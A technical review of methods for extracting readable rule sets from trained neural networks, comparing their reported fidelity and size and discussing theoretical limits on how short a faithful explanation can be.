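| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 102.9 | 72.4% | 5.8 | 47.3–97.5% |

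The cut in length reduced accuracy very little. Across the three datasets and three ways of dividing the patients, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.3. Kodavanti and colleagues argue that the limit on size keeps the search from fitting noise. However, they chose one rule set from each run by its accuracy within the network's normal range, a measure they define as a score on withheld test cases. Selecting rule sets on the test cases tends to inflate the reported accuracy.

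These figures are accuracies. Kodavanti and colleagues don't report fidelity on held-out cases, and the accuracies reveal little about it, as the last column of the table shows. On the diabetes data, fidelity could be anywhere from 47.3% to 97.5%, because the network and the rules must both be right on at least 47.3% of patients and must disagree on at least 2.5%. The breast cancer data are the exception. The network made no mistakes on them, to the precision reported, so the rules' fidelity equals their accuracy. Rule sets with one or two conditions agreed with that network on 94.7% of patients, which suggests that one or two measurements are enough to decide most of these cases.

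For comparison, Kodavanti and colleagues ran EVOTER, the same kind of search applied to the correct answers instead of the network's. When agreement was the only aim, rules learned from the network's answers did better in seven of nine comparisons on patients within the normal range. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out errors in the original labels. With the limit on size, rules learned from the network's answers did better in only four of the nine. The researchers also describe NeuroRule's short rule sets as consistently smaller than EVOTER's, but three of the nine were larger. So when the rules have to be short, these results give little reason to train a network first and learn from it, though someone who wants to explain an existing network still has to learn the rules from its answers.

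Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules from invented cases alone, giving each feature a random value within its observed range and labelling the cases with the network. Accuracy on real patients within the normal range fell in all nine comparisons, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points. The researchers suspect that the rules were reproducing the network's behaviour where training data had been sparse. One would expect TREPAN's invented cases to reduce accuracy too, though TREPAN limits the loss by keeping the real examples and following each feature's actual distribution. GLocalX lost at most about three points of fidelity when Setzu and colleagues replaced the real cases with ones drawn from an estimate of how the features vary together.

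### Current methods beside TREPAN

Neither Setzu and colleagues nor Kodavanti and colleagues ran TREPAN on their networks, so their figures don't show whether GLocalX or NeuroRule does better than TREPAN. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared TREPAN and other extractors with their own method, a tree learner that penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. They used eight datasets and networks with two hidden layers, and repeated everything 100 times.

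CORTEX had higher fidelity than TREPAN on all eight datasets. The gap was small on the two datasets with only two classes, credit risk (87.5% against 83.2%) and edible versus poisonous mushrooms (99.9% against 98.8%). It was very large on datasets with many classes, such as abalone, with 29 classes (84.1% against 48.1%), and yeast, with ten (91.3% against 40.9%). CORTEX needed about 12 rules for credit risk and 42 for abalone.

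The comparison has two faults. First, Kopanja and colleagues appear to have fitted the surrogates to the same test cases on which they then measured fidelity. An ordinary decision tree scored 100% on every dataset, as it would if it had memorised the answers. This may have put TREPAN at a disadvantage, since it also fits invented cases that don't count towards the score. Second, the reported sizes for TREPAN can't be right. They are about 1,500 rules on every dataset, with a standard deviation of about 885 each time. Trees fitted to eight different problems would not produce such similar numbers, but a counter that wasn't reset between repetitions would. In their summary of earlier work, Kopanja and colleagues report that Martens and colleagues found in 2007 that TREPAN consistently beat C4.5 at imitating support vector machines, with trees about as easy to read but more computation. Newer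 methods probably do improve on TREPAN when there are many classes, but there is little evidence that they do for yes-or-no tasks.

One thing that TREPAN lacks is a guarantee about cases outside the test set. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, supply one for a related algorithm, TREPAC. It draws a single sample of m cases from a fixed distribution, labels them with the model, and fits a tree that gets at most k of them wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree's fidelity on new cases from the same distribution is at least 1 − ε, provided that m ≥ k/ε and

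m ≥ (1/ε) × [ln(|H| (k + 1) ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

where |H| is the number of trees that the algorithm could have produced. The larger the choice of trees, the more cases it takes to rule out one that fits the sample by luck.

The proof assumes that one of those trees matches the model exactly, which is a strong assumption when the tree is small and the network is large. Ozaki and colleagues tried the method on four versions of BERT, a language model, using it to predict "he" or "she" for a person with a given period of birth, region and occupation. The most frequent rule in the extracted trees was that a nurse is "she". They set ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, which corresponds to 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. The formula then required between 124 and 546 cases, depending on the size of the tree and the errors allowed. But their template can produce only 360 different sentences, so they could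 have run all of them through the model and counted how often the tree disagreed with it.

Ozaki and colleagues leave TREPAN's sampling method to future work. When an algorithm draws cases to satisfy the conditions at a particular leaf, those cases no longer come from the distribution the guarantee covers.

A stricter requirement is that the surrogate give the same answer as the model on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this exact equivalence from fidelity measured on a finite set of cases. It cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed that any random forest can be converted into a single tree of the smallest possible size that computes the same function. They also proved that checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all cases.

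Some recent work has dropped the limit on size because the rules will be checked by software. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to the decisions of neural networks that control a group of cooperating agents, so that a program can check the trees for safety. It uses 100,000 recorded decisions and, like the simplest methods, covers only situations that came up. At depth 15, each tree has about 1,800 tests, 120 times the limit that Craven and Shavlik set for a human reader.

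## Rules built from the network's units

A query-based method provides evidence only about the inputs it tries. The weights determine the network's output for every possible input, so rules built from them could in principle hold for all of them. A single unit is easy to rewrite as rules, so most of the difficulty is in combining the rules of many units.

### From hidden units to inputs

The basic method treats each hidden unit as a switch that is on when its output passes some threshold. It finds which combinations of inputs, or units in the layer below, turn each unit on. It then replaces each condition on a hidden unit with the rules for that unit, layer by layer, until only conditions on the inputs remain.

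Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, work through an example with two on/off inputs, where the correct answer is yes when exactly one input is on. Their network has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. Working backwards from the output, they first use C5.0, a standard tree learner, to find that the answer is no when a certain unit in the second hidden layer outputs −0.372 or less. They then label each training case by whether it meets this condition and run C5.0 on the outputs of the first hidden layer. The condition holds when a certain unit in that layer outputs at most 0.223 or more than 0.746. A final run on the inputs shows that this first-layer unit outputs at most 0.223 when both inputs are off and more than 0.746 when both are on.

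Substituting these results gives a complete rule set: the answer is yes if exactly one input is on, and no otherwise. The rules are correct for all four input combinations and depend on only two of the six hidden units.

C5.0 took these thresholds from the training cases, so the method needs data as well as the units. Some older methods search the weights directly. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) gives SUBSET as a typical example. SUBSET looks for sets of incoming links that are together strong enough to turn a unit on, and writes each set as a rule.

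Treating a unit as either on or off loses information if its output can take values in between. Suppose an output unit adds the outputs of two hidden units, and the network outputs yes when the total is above 1.2. If the hidden units output 0.55 each, the total is 1.1 and the network outputs no. A method that counts any output above 0.5 as a full 1 gets a total of 2 and outputs yes. Using more levels reduces this error but creates more combinations to follow. Five units have 32 combinations with two levels each and 243 with three.

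### How the rules multiply

Even one unit can need a great many rules. A majority vote among 21 inputs takes 352,716 ordinary rules or a single m-of-n rule. Substitution greatly increases the number of rules, because every way of turning on one unit can combine with every way of turning on another. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) gives the number of combinations to check as n^p for a unit with p units below it, each with n rules.

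The number of rules grows quickly with depth, even in a small network. Suppose a network has 125 on/off inputs in groups of five. Each group feeds one of 25 first-layer units, each group of five first-layer units feeds one of five second-layer units, and those five feed the output unit. Every unit is on when at least three of the five inputs or units feeding it are on. Each first-layer unit then needs ten rules of three conditions. A second-layer unit also has ten rules of three conditions, but each condition refers to a first-layer unit with ten rules of its own, so it needs 10 × 10³ = 10,000 rules over the inputs. The output unit needs 10 × 10,000³, or ten trillion, each with 27 conditions. None of these rules is redundant, because no two units share an input.

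Yet 31 m-of-n rules, one per unit, describe the same network exactly if the rules can refer to hidden units. The number of rules explodes when they must be ordinary rules that mention only inputs. But a rule such as "at least three of units 4 to 8 are on" is useful only to a reader who knows what those units respond to, and the units of a trained network rarely have a simple meaning.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of rules. Nguyen and colleagues say that Towell's MofN algorithm, which extracts m-of-n rules directly, overcomes some of SUBSET's limits, including its poor scaling and repeated rules. Lal and Mithal describe a method by Tsukimoto that limits the number of conditions in a rule, which keeps the computation manageable as inputs are added. In the 125-input network, though, every valid rule for a yes has at least 27 conditions, so a lower limit would exclude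 them all. FERNN trains the network so that unimportant links get small weights, then removes those links before extracting rules. This produces fewer rules but requires control over the network's training.

### DeepRED, ECLAIRE and CGXplain

Most of the early methods assumed a single hidden layer. DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, extends an earlier method, CRED, to deeper networks. It fits decision trees that describe each layer's units in terms of the layer below, then substitutes one set of rules into the next, as in Trieu and Son's example. Lal and Mithal note that DeepRED assumes units behave roughly like switches, and that its designers adapted two pruning methods, including FERNN, to speed it up.

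Repeated substitution can also accumulate errors. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023) observe in *CGXplain* that input rules rarely reproduce a hidden layer perfectly, and that the mistakes pass from layer to layer. If a rule has three conditions on hidden units, and the input rules for each condition are wrong in 5% of cases, up to 15% of cases could have at least one condition wrong.

ECLAIRE, published in 2021 by Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, avoids much of the multiplication. It fits rules that predict the network's final answer from each hidden layer, then translates them clause by clause into conditions on the inputs. The final rule set pools the rules from all the layers, so the number of rules from each layer is added rather than multiplied. Hemker and colleagues say that ECLAIRE beats other unit-based methods on fidelity, rule-set size and running time, but that rule sets from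 such methods are still often too large to help a reader, and some contain thousands of rules.

CGXplain replaces the tree learner inside ECLAIRE with linear programming, a standard technique for choosing quantities that minimize a total under fixed limits. Here the total includes the rule set's errors and its numbers of rules and conditions. Listing every possible rule would take too long, so CGXplain starts with a few, finds the best combination of them, and uses that solution to search for a new rule that would lower the total. It repeats this until no new rule helps. The technique is called column generation because each new rule adds a column to the table that represents the problem.

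CGXplain first runs this learner on the network's answers, which gives an ordinary query-based rule set. It then examines one hidden layer at a time:

1. It marks the training cases on which the rule set and the network disagree.
2. It learns rules that predict these disagreements from the layer's outputs.
3. For each such rule, it tries combinations of input conditions and chooses the one that matches the rule on the most training cases.
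4. It adds the translated rule to the rule set only if this raises fidelity.

The third step goes straight from a hidden layer to the inputs, so errors don't build up across layers.

Hemker and colleagues tested CGXplain on five tasks, with five random splits of the data for each. In the XOR task, each of 1,000 cases has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes when exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. The MAGIC task is to tell gamma rays from background radiation in some 19,000 simulated telescope images. Two tasks use genetic and clinical data on breast cancer, with at least 1,000 inputs per patient, and the last, FICO, is to predict whether 10,459 homeowners will repay a line of credit. The table gives fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets. For the second column, the column-generation learner used the correct answers, without access to the network.

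| Task | Column generation, no network | C5.0 tree from the network's answers | ECLAIRE | CGXplain, answers only | CGXplain, with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 78.0% (5.2) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 92.4% (3.6) |
| MAGIC | 85.7% (5.2) | 85.4% (57.8) | 87.4% (392.2) | 90.4% (5.0) | 91.5% (7.4) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.1% (5.0) | 89.3% (21.8) | 94.7% (48.3) | 93.7% (4.2) | 94.7% (5.9) |
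| Breast cancer, tissue type | 88.5% (4.0) | 89.3% (12.8) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 89.6% (6.8) |
| FICO | 86.4% (3.3) | 72.7% (34.8) | 66.5% (161) | 91.1% (3.6) | 92.4% (5.1) |

The FICO figures for C5.0 and ECLAIRE are probably misprints. The network was right on just over 70% of applicants, and most of the other rule sets were about as accurate, but the published accuracies for C5.0 and ECLAIRE are 81.8% and 84.9%. If someone swapped the fidelity and accuracy columns, those numbers are the true fidelities, and both are below the 86.4% fidelity of rules learned without the network.

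Hemker and colleagues claim that CGXplain cuts the size of rule sets by more than 80%. The claim holds against ECLAIRE on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, breast cancer tissue type, CGXplain used 77% fewer rules and 57% fewer conditions. For MAGIC, they report 11.6 conditions both with and without the hidden layers, although using the hidden layers added rules. One of those counts must be wrong, but the reduction is very large either way.

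The hidden layers account for little of the improvement. They raised CGXplain's fidelity by 0 to 1.3 points, and results on every real task except FICO varied by at least 0.9 points between splits. They did help a weaker learner. C5.0 searches greedily and, as expected, failed on XOR, with a fidelity of 53%. ECLAIRE reached 91.4% using the hidden layers, where the network had already combined the two features. But column generation did slightly better using only the network's outputs, with fewer than four rules. In these tests, a better search for rules largely made up for not using the information in the units.

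On the three real tasks with reliable figures, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most 2.6 points higher than that of rules from a learner that had never used the network, and ECLAIRE needed many times as many rules. On tissue type, the gain was 0.9 points.

CGXplain does have the advantage of consistency, which fidelity doesn't measure. When Hemker and colleagues reran both methods on the same network with a different random seed, CGXplain produced identical rules, while ECLAIRE produced different ones. Someone checking a network with ECLAIRE would reasonably wonder which set of rules to believe.

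### Rules that keep the hidden units

Trieu and Son avoid the final substitution by leaving the hidden units in the rules. Their system writes each layer's rules as part of a logic program, in a language called answer set programming, and a solver works out the consequences for any input. They state that the program grows in proportion to the network's size, and concede that this can make it hard to inspect by eye. They suggest using it to find out which inputs and hidden units matter, or to generate an explanation for one case at a time.

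Trieu and Son tested their method on the same XOR task as Hemker and colleagues, and on a harder version in which the answer is yes when an odd number of the first three features round to 1. On the harder task, a tree learned directly from the data was right in 52.3% of cases, little better than chance. Networks with a single hidden layer reached 90% to 92%, and the extracted programs reached 81% to 83%. These results are stronger evidence than CGXplain's that using the hidden units helps, but the comparison is only with a tree that picks one feature at a time. They didn't try column generation or any other query-based learner that might handle three features at once.

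They call the programs faithful because their accuracy is close to the network's, but fidelity is as uncertain here as it was for NeuroRule. With 128 hidden units, the network was right on 91.9% of the harder cases and the program on 83.4%, so they could agree on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases. The method also fits the rules for the last step to the correct answers in the training data rather than to the network's answers. In Zhou's terms, this makes it partly rule extraction *using* the network.

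The program was useful for a different purpose, which was reducing the size of the network. Trieu and Son scored each hidden unit by how often it appeared in the rules and found that a few units accounted for most of the appearances. They then trained a network with ten hidden units instead of 128. Its accuracy was 92.1%, slightly above that of the larger network.

Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, also use rule conditions that combine inputs, though their rules don't mention hidden units by name. To get networks that run on small, cheap chips, they first train a small network to imitate a large one. Each hidden unit has a smooth curve, a Bernstein polynomial, whose shape the network learns. They divide each first-layer unit's curve at its peaks, troughs and changes of curvature, and at evenly spaced points. Each piece corresponds to a range of values for the unit's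 weighted sum of the inputs, and a rule condition specifies such a range, for example "this weighted sum lies between 0.2 and 0.5".

The method combines up to three bands into a rule. In tests on the Adult census income dataset, it searched for rules whose output matched at least 85% of the training cases they covered, then selected those that covered many new cases without much overlap. To shorten the conditions, it set all but the seven largest weights in each sum to zero. If several rules apply to a case, the method uses the one with the best training record. A small decision tree handles the cases that no rule covers.

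For five small networks trained on Adult, this produced 29 to 85 rules, with about two conditions each. The rules covered 77.6% to 95.8% of test cases. Including the cases left to the decision tree, the system was right on 81.7% to 83.2%, compared with 84.3% to 84.6% for the small networks. Gamal El-Din and colleagues compared a shorter rule set with a longer one for each network. In every comparison, the longer set covered more cases but was less accurate overall, presumably because its additional rules did worse than the decision tree they replaced.

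These rules look short, but a condition can combine up to seven inputs, so two conditions can involve 14 weights. They also describe the small network, not the large one it imitates. Gamal El-Din and colleagues report accuracy instead of fidelity, so even for the small network, fidelity could be anywhere from about 68% to 99% in the best case. This hardly matters to a chip designer. On a network with 128 hidden units, the rules reduced hardware multiplier blocks from 301 to 30, and accuracy fell by just under two points.

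### Exact rule lists

Lal and Mithal's method, NN2Rules, shows how long a description has to be to match a network exactly. It works on small networks whose inputs are all categories, such as marital status, so numerical inputs must first be sorted into a few bins.

The method also works for rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind in current networks. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so treating it as on or off would discard the size of its output. NN2Rules therefore records a formula with each rule. Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour, red or yellow, and its size. Both hidden units output 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds the two, subtracts 1, and outputs yes if the result is at least zero. The exact rule list has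 two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big", and a default of no.

To limit the n^p combinations, NN2Rules requires every rule to list the features in a fixed order, starting with the first. Two rules are then compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, so the program can merge sorted lists in a single pass instead of trying every pair. But the fixed order makes the rule list longer than necessary. In Lal and Mithal's Nursery data, which covers applications to nursery schools, a rule that depended only on the eighth feature would have to appear 3,240 times, once for every combination of values of the other seven. They acknowledge this fragmentation and leave a remedy to future work.

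The tests used networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units. The rule counts include only the rules for a yes, since an input that satisfies none of them gets a no. The table also gives a shorter list, which leaves out the rules that no training case satisfies.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
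|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

These networks have only nine hidden units, yet one of them needed nearly 13,000 rules. Some of that length comes from the fixed order, so a better method might find a shorter exact list. Many rules also hardly ever matter: on Adult, removing about 96% of the rules changed the answer on fewer than 1% of test cases. Lal and Mithal sorted the rules by how many training cases they cover and found that the first ones account for most of the fidelity. Fidelity rose fastest on Adult and slowest on Cars.

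On Nursery, dropping just 38 rules from the exact list left it matching the network on 98.5% of test cases but on only 53.1% of the network's mistakes. A decision tree fitted to the network's answers on the training data had almost the same overall fidelity, 98.4%, and matched 87.5% of those mistakes. The dropped rules apply only to combinations of features that never occurred in training, where a network is especially likely to go wrong. Shortening an exact list by removing unused rules may therefore remove the ones that would have revealed the network's mistakes.

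Looking inside the network gave a modest advantage on the other datasets too. On Cars, the tree fitted to the network's answers had slightly higher overall fidelity than the shorter list (95.1% against 94.5%), but it matched only 38.5% of the network's errors.

### Exact trees of weighted sums

A network of ReLUs also has an exact description when its inputs are ordinary numbers. Each unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero, so once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues use this to turn a network into a decision tree. The tree checks one unit at a time to see whether its weighted sum is above zero. The first layer's checks determine which of its units are active, so the second layer's sums can also be written in terms of the inputs. Each leaf contains the weighted sum that determines the answer for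 its region.

The tree does the same calculation as the network, so its fidelity is 100%. Its maximum size doubles with each additional unit. Ten hidden units have 1,024 combinations of active and inactive, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Many combinations can never occur because their conditions contradict each other, and the algorithm removes those. For networks with two layers of five units, Nguyen and colleagues got about 10 to 110 rules on 18 classification tasks. Networks that steered a simulated sheepdog needed 232 rules for gathering the sheep and 282 for driving them.

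Each rule still has to specify the state of nearly every unit, which takes between nine and eleven conditions. In one task, the network decides whether a patch of an image shows human skin from its levels of red, green and blue. One rule from an ordinary C5.0 tree says that a patch is skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. A rule from the exact tree has eleven conditions, each a weighted sum. The first is

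−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23

A reader can check this condition for a given patch but would struggle to say what kind of colour it describes, let alone what all eleven conditions describe together. The exact tree gave about 29 rules for this task on average. Written out separately, these rules contain about 1,270 weights and thresholds, more than 20 times the network's 56. The individual rules in the C5.0 trees were easier to read, but the trees needed about 48 rules and matched the network on only 91.9% of cases.

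Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the rules as plots. If red is fixed at 255, for example, a map of blue against green shows which colours a rule accepts. This makes the exact rules about as easy to understand as the simple ones, but it works only when two or three inputs matter at once. They also tried a compromise method that learns a tree from the last hidden layer and rewrites its conditions as weighted sums of the inputs. On the skin task, it needed only about eight rules and had a fidelity of 92.6%.

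### Networks that are formulas

Another approach restricts the network in advance so that its units correspond to logical operations. Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, is well suited to this because its operations are simple sums. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and "x or y" is x + y, or 1 if the sum exceeds 1. A unit that adds its inputs and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 can therefore compute any of these operations.

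The two-switch task needs only three such units. One computes x − y, cut off at zero, which is "x and not y". Another computes y − x, also cut off at zero, which is "y and not x". The output unit adds the two, which is "or". The network therefore implements the formula "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" exactly, with no extraction step.

Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that such formulas can express exactly the continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number weights and constants. A network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 therefore has an exact formula if all its weights and constants are whole numbers and every unit cuts off its output at 0 and 1. Ordinary training produces fractional weights, and rounding them can change the network's answers. For example, a unit that averages two inputs has two weights of 0.5, so it has no exact formula. Rounding both weights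 up to 1 turns the average into "or", and rounding them down to 0 makes the output constant.

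## The argument that a short rule set must differ from the network

Lal and Mithal needed nearly 13,000 rules to describe a network with nine hidden units exactly. A list short enough to read will usually be wrong on some inputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes such errors the basis of a general argument against explaining complex models with simpler ones. She argues that an explanation that matched the model on every input would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation worth keeping beside the original must therefore differ from it on some inputs.

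In this argument, two models are equal if they always give the same answer, even if they work differently inside. Some networks have short exact descriptions, as the majority vote does when m-of-n rules are allowed. Rudin accepts this and says that such a model would simply be interpretable. So either a short exact rule set exists, and the user can run the rules instead of the network, or every short rule set is wrong for at least one input. The argument does not establish which is true of a given network, or how often the short rules are wrong.

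Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs and is wrong on the rest. She concludes that a user who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This is too pessimistic for a single case, because anyone with access to the network can run the case through both and see whether they agree. But this check doesn't help with people who have not applied yet, and predicting the network's decisions about them is one of the main reasons for wanting a global explanation.

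### Training a readable model instead

Rudin's remedy is to train a readable model from the start. For models made of rules, she proposes choosing the model f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

Here λ is the accuracy that the designer would give up to make the model one unit shorter. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. The rules then make the decisions themselves, so fidelity to a separate network is not an issue.

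Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. CORELS, an algorithm that solves this problem exactly for ordered lists of rules, produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. She reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors and is consulted by American courts in bail and parole decisions.

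The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Wang and Lin, in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, call some loss of predictive performance "often inevitable", especially when the model has to satisfy users with diverse backgrounds or high standards for interpretability. Rudin calls the need for such a loss a myth, but her claim mainly concerns structured data, whose features already mean something to people. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, though she thinks some forms of readability can be built in there without losing accuracy.

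*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) describes the supposed trade-off as part of researchers' collective imagination, not a quantitative measure, and asks whether it exists. The paper also notes that explanations of complex models can be manipulated. *Not being able to say why you see a 2* (2021), a blog post that largely sides with Rudin, concedes that simple models do not yet match black boxes in some applications.

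COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. In the pneumonia project, choosing the readable model over the networks meant accepting lower accuracy at the time. Whether a readable model is less accurate has to be tested for each task, and one of Rudin's policy proposals would force that test by making organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Using a readable model instead, as she recommends, doesn't help someone who must understand a network that is already running.

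### A proof using program length

Rudin's argument becomes a theorem once "simpler" has an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

Let f be the function that the network computes and g the function that the rule set computes, and suppose K(g) < K(f). If g(x) = f(x) for every input x, then the shortest program for g also computes f. That would make K(f) at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption. So the rules and the network differ on at least one input. Rules in ordinary notation need a program to read and apply them. If that program takes c bits, a rule set of r bits must differ from the network whenever r + c < K(f).

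The proof guarantees only that the rule set and the network differ on at least one input. For example, a network with 20 on/off inputs might output yes for a single arbitrary combination. A program for this network has to store that combination, so the rule set "always no" is simpler and must be wrong somewhere, but it is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

K(f) is also a property of the function, not of the network that computes it. A network with a million weights may compute a majority vote, which takes one line of code. Trieu and Son's networks did their task slightly better with ten hidden units than with 128, which suggests that much of a network's size can be unnecessary. No algorithm computes K(f) for every function, so a user can't rely on calculating it to check whether it is small. Finding a short exact rule set proves that K(f) is small, but such a rule set may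 exist even if a search fails to find it.

In the other direction, a short program doesn't guarantee a short rule set. For example, a network might output yes when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. A program only has to count the inputs that are on and check whether the total is odd, but an exact list of ordinary rules needs 524,288 rules with 20 conditions each. Approximation doesn't help much, since any rule that leaves out even one input is right on exactly half the cases it covers. The theorem doesn't predict this difficulty, because the network's function has such a short program.

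### How much error a short description must have

A counting argument gives a much stronger result for functions chosen at random. Suppose we choose a yes/no function of n on/off inputs by tossing a coin for each of the N = 2ⁿ input combinations. There are 2^N possible functions. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of at most k bits, and each describes one function. For an error δ of up to one half, the number of functions that differ from a given one on at most a share δ of inputs is no more than 2^(H(δ)N), where

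H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

is the binary entropy of δ. It is 0 when δ is 0 and 1 when δ is one half. For the descriptions to come within δ of at least half of all functions, we need

2^(k+1) × 2^(H(δ)N) ≥ 2^(N−1)

and therefore k ≥ (1 − H(δ))N − 2.

With 20 inputs, N is 1,048,576, and the bound gives these lengths:

| Fidelity required | Error δ | 1 − H(δ) | Bits needed for a typical random function |
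|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1,049,000 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.919 | 964,000 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.531 | 557,000 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.189 | 198,000 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.029 | 30,000 |

A readable rule set is much shorter than these lengths. Each condition in an ordinary rule requires one of the 20 inputs to be on or off, which makes 40 possibilities, or about 5.3 bits. Ten rules of three conditions each therefore take about 160 bits. Rule sets of that size are so few compared with the number of functions that, for a typical random function, none reaches even 50.8% fidelity.

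This is a worst case, and trained networks are far from it because they are not random functions. A network with 20 inputs and a single hidden layer of ten units has 221 weights and constants, which take 7,072 bits to store at 32 bits each. Those bits and a short program for running the network describe it exactly, in about one eightieth of the length that a random function needs for 90% fidelity. A network this small can't compute a typical random function of its inputs, and the gap in description length grows with more inputs because N doubles with each one.

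For real networks, the counting argument depends on how many clearly different functions training could have produced. Suppose there are M of them, and any two disagree on more than a fraction 2δ of inputs. Then no single description can be within δ of two of them, so covering all M to that accuracy requires descriptions of about log₂ M bits. There is no obvious way to estimate M for a task such as credit scoring, so a lender can't use the argument to calculate what fidelity to expect.

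### Stronger claims that fail

A description of a random function can be noticeably shorter than the full table of answers and still be wrong on less than a quarter of inputs. For example, it can store three quarters of the table and, for the remaining quarter, always give whichever answer is more common there. The stored answers are all right and at least half of the guesses are, so the error is at most one eighth. With 20 binary inputs, this description takes about 786,000 bits, compared with 1,049,000 for the full table. As the table above shows, the counting argument rules out an error below a quarter only for descriptions shorter than about 198,000 bits, or 19% of the full table.

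A rule set simpler than the network can still have a measured fidelity of 100%. The theorem guarantees that the two differ on some input, but that input may never occur. Suppose a network handles pensioners under 30 in some elaborate way, and nobody under 30 has a pension. Rules that ignore this behaviour are simpler than the network and agree with it on every real applicant. Their fidelity is 100% until a change in the law gives some people under 30 a pension. That would be a distribution shift, a change between the inputs used to fit the rules and the inputs they are later applied to.

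The theory has a version for networks that output a number, and it is easy to make the same kind of mistake with it. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and moving the inputs by some distance moves the output by at most that distance (a Lipschitz condition). One can then describe the function to within 0.1 by cutting the space of inputs into cubes and recording one value for each. This takes 64 cubes for two inputs, with eight along each side, and 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, for ten inputs.

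Some functions of ten inputs are that hard to describe, or nearly so. We can construct such functions by dividing the input space into 4¹⁰ cubes, about a million, and putting either a peak 0.125 high or a dip 0.125 deep in the middle of each. A description accurate to 0.1 everywhere has to specify which cubes have peaks and which have dips, and for most of these functions that takes about a million bits. But no lower bound of this kind can hold for every function that satisfies the condition, because a constant function also satisfies it and can be described exactly by a single number, however many inputs it has.

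### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

These results all concern only the network itself. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) also consider its task and performance. They prove that no system can operate in a complex environment, perform well there, and also have a short, completely faithful explanation. They use shortness in place of interpretability because shortness is much easier to define and an explanation too long to read can't be interpretable.

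Their definition of complete faithfulness is strict. Someone who applies a fixed, mechanical procedure to the explanation must be able to calculate, to any precision, the probability that the system gives any particular output. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives output y for input x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Let e be a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on x, with |e| characters of at most L bits each. Then

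−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, x or y. The same inequality holds on average over any distribution of inputs and correct outputs. The average of the first term then measures performance, because it is small when the system gives high probability to the correct outputs.

This is because a faithful explanation helps to compress the output. A program can use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output, then identify y with a code of about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together make a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The term with the factor 2 accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

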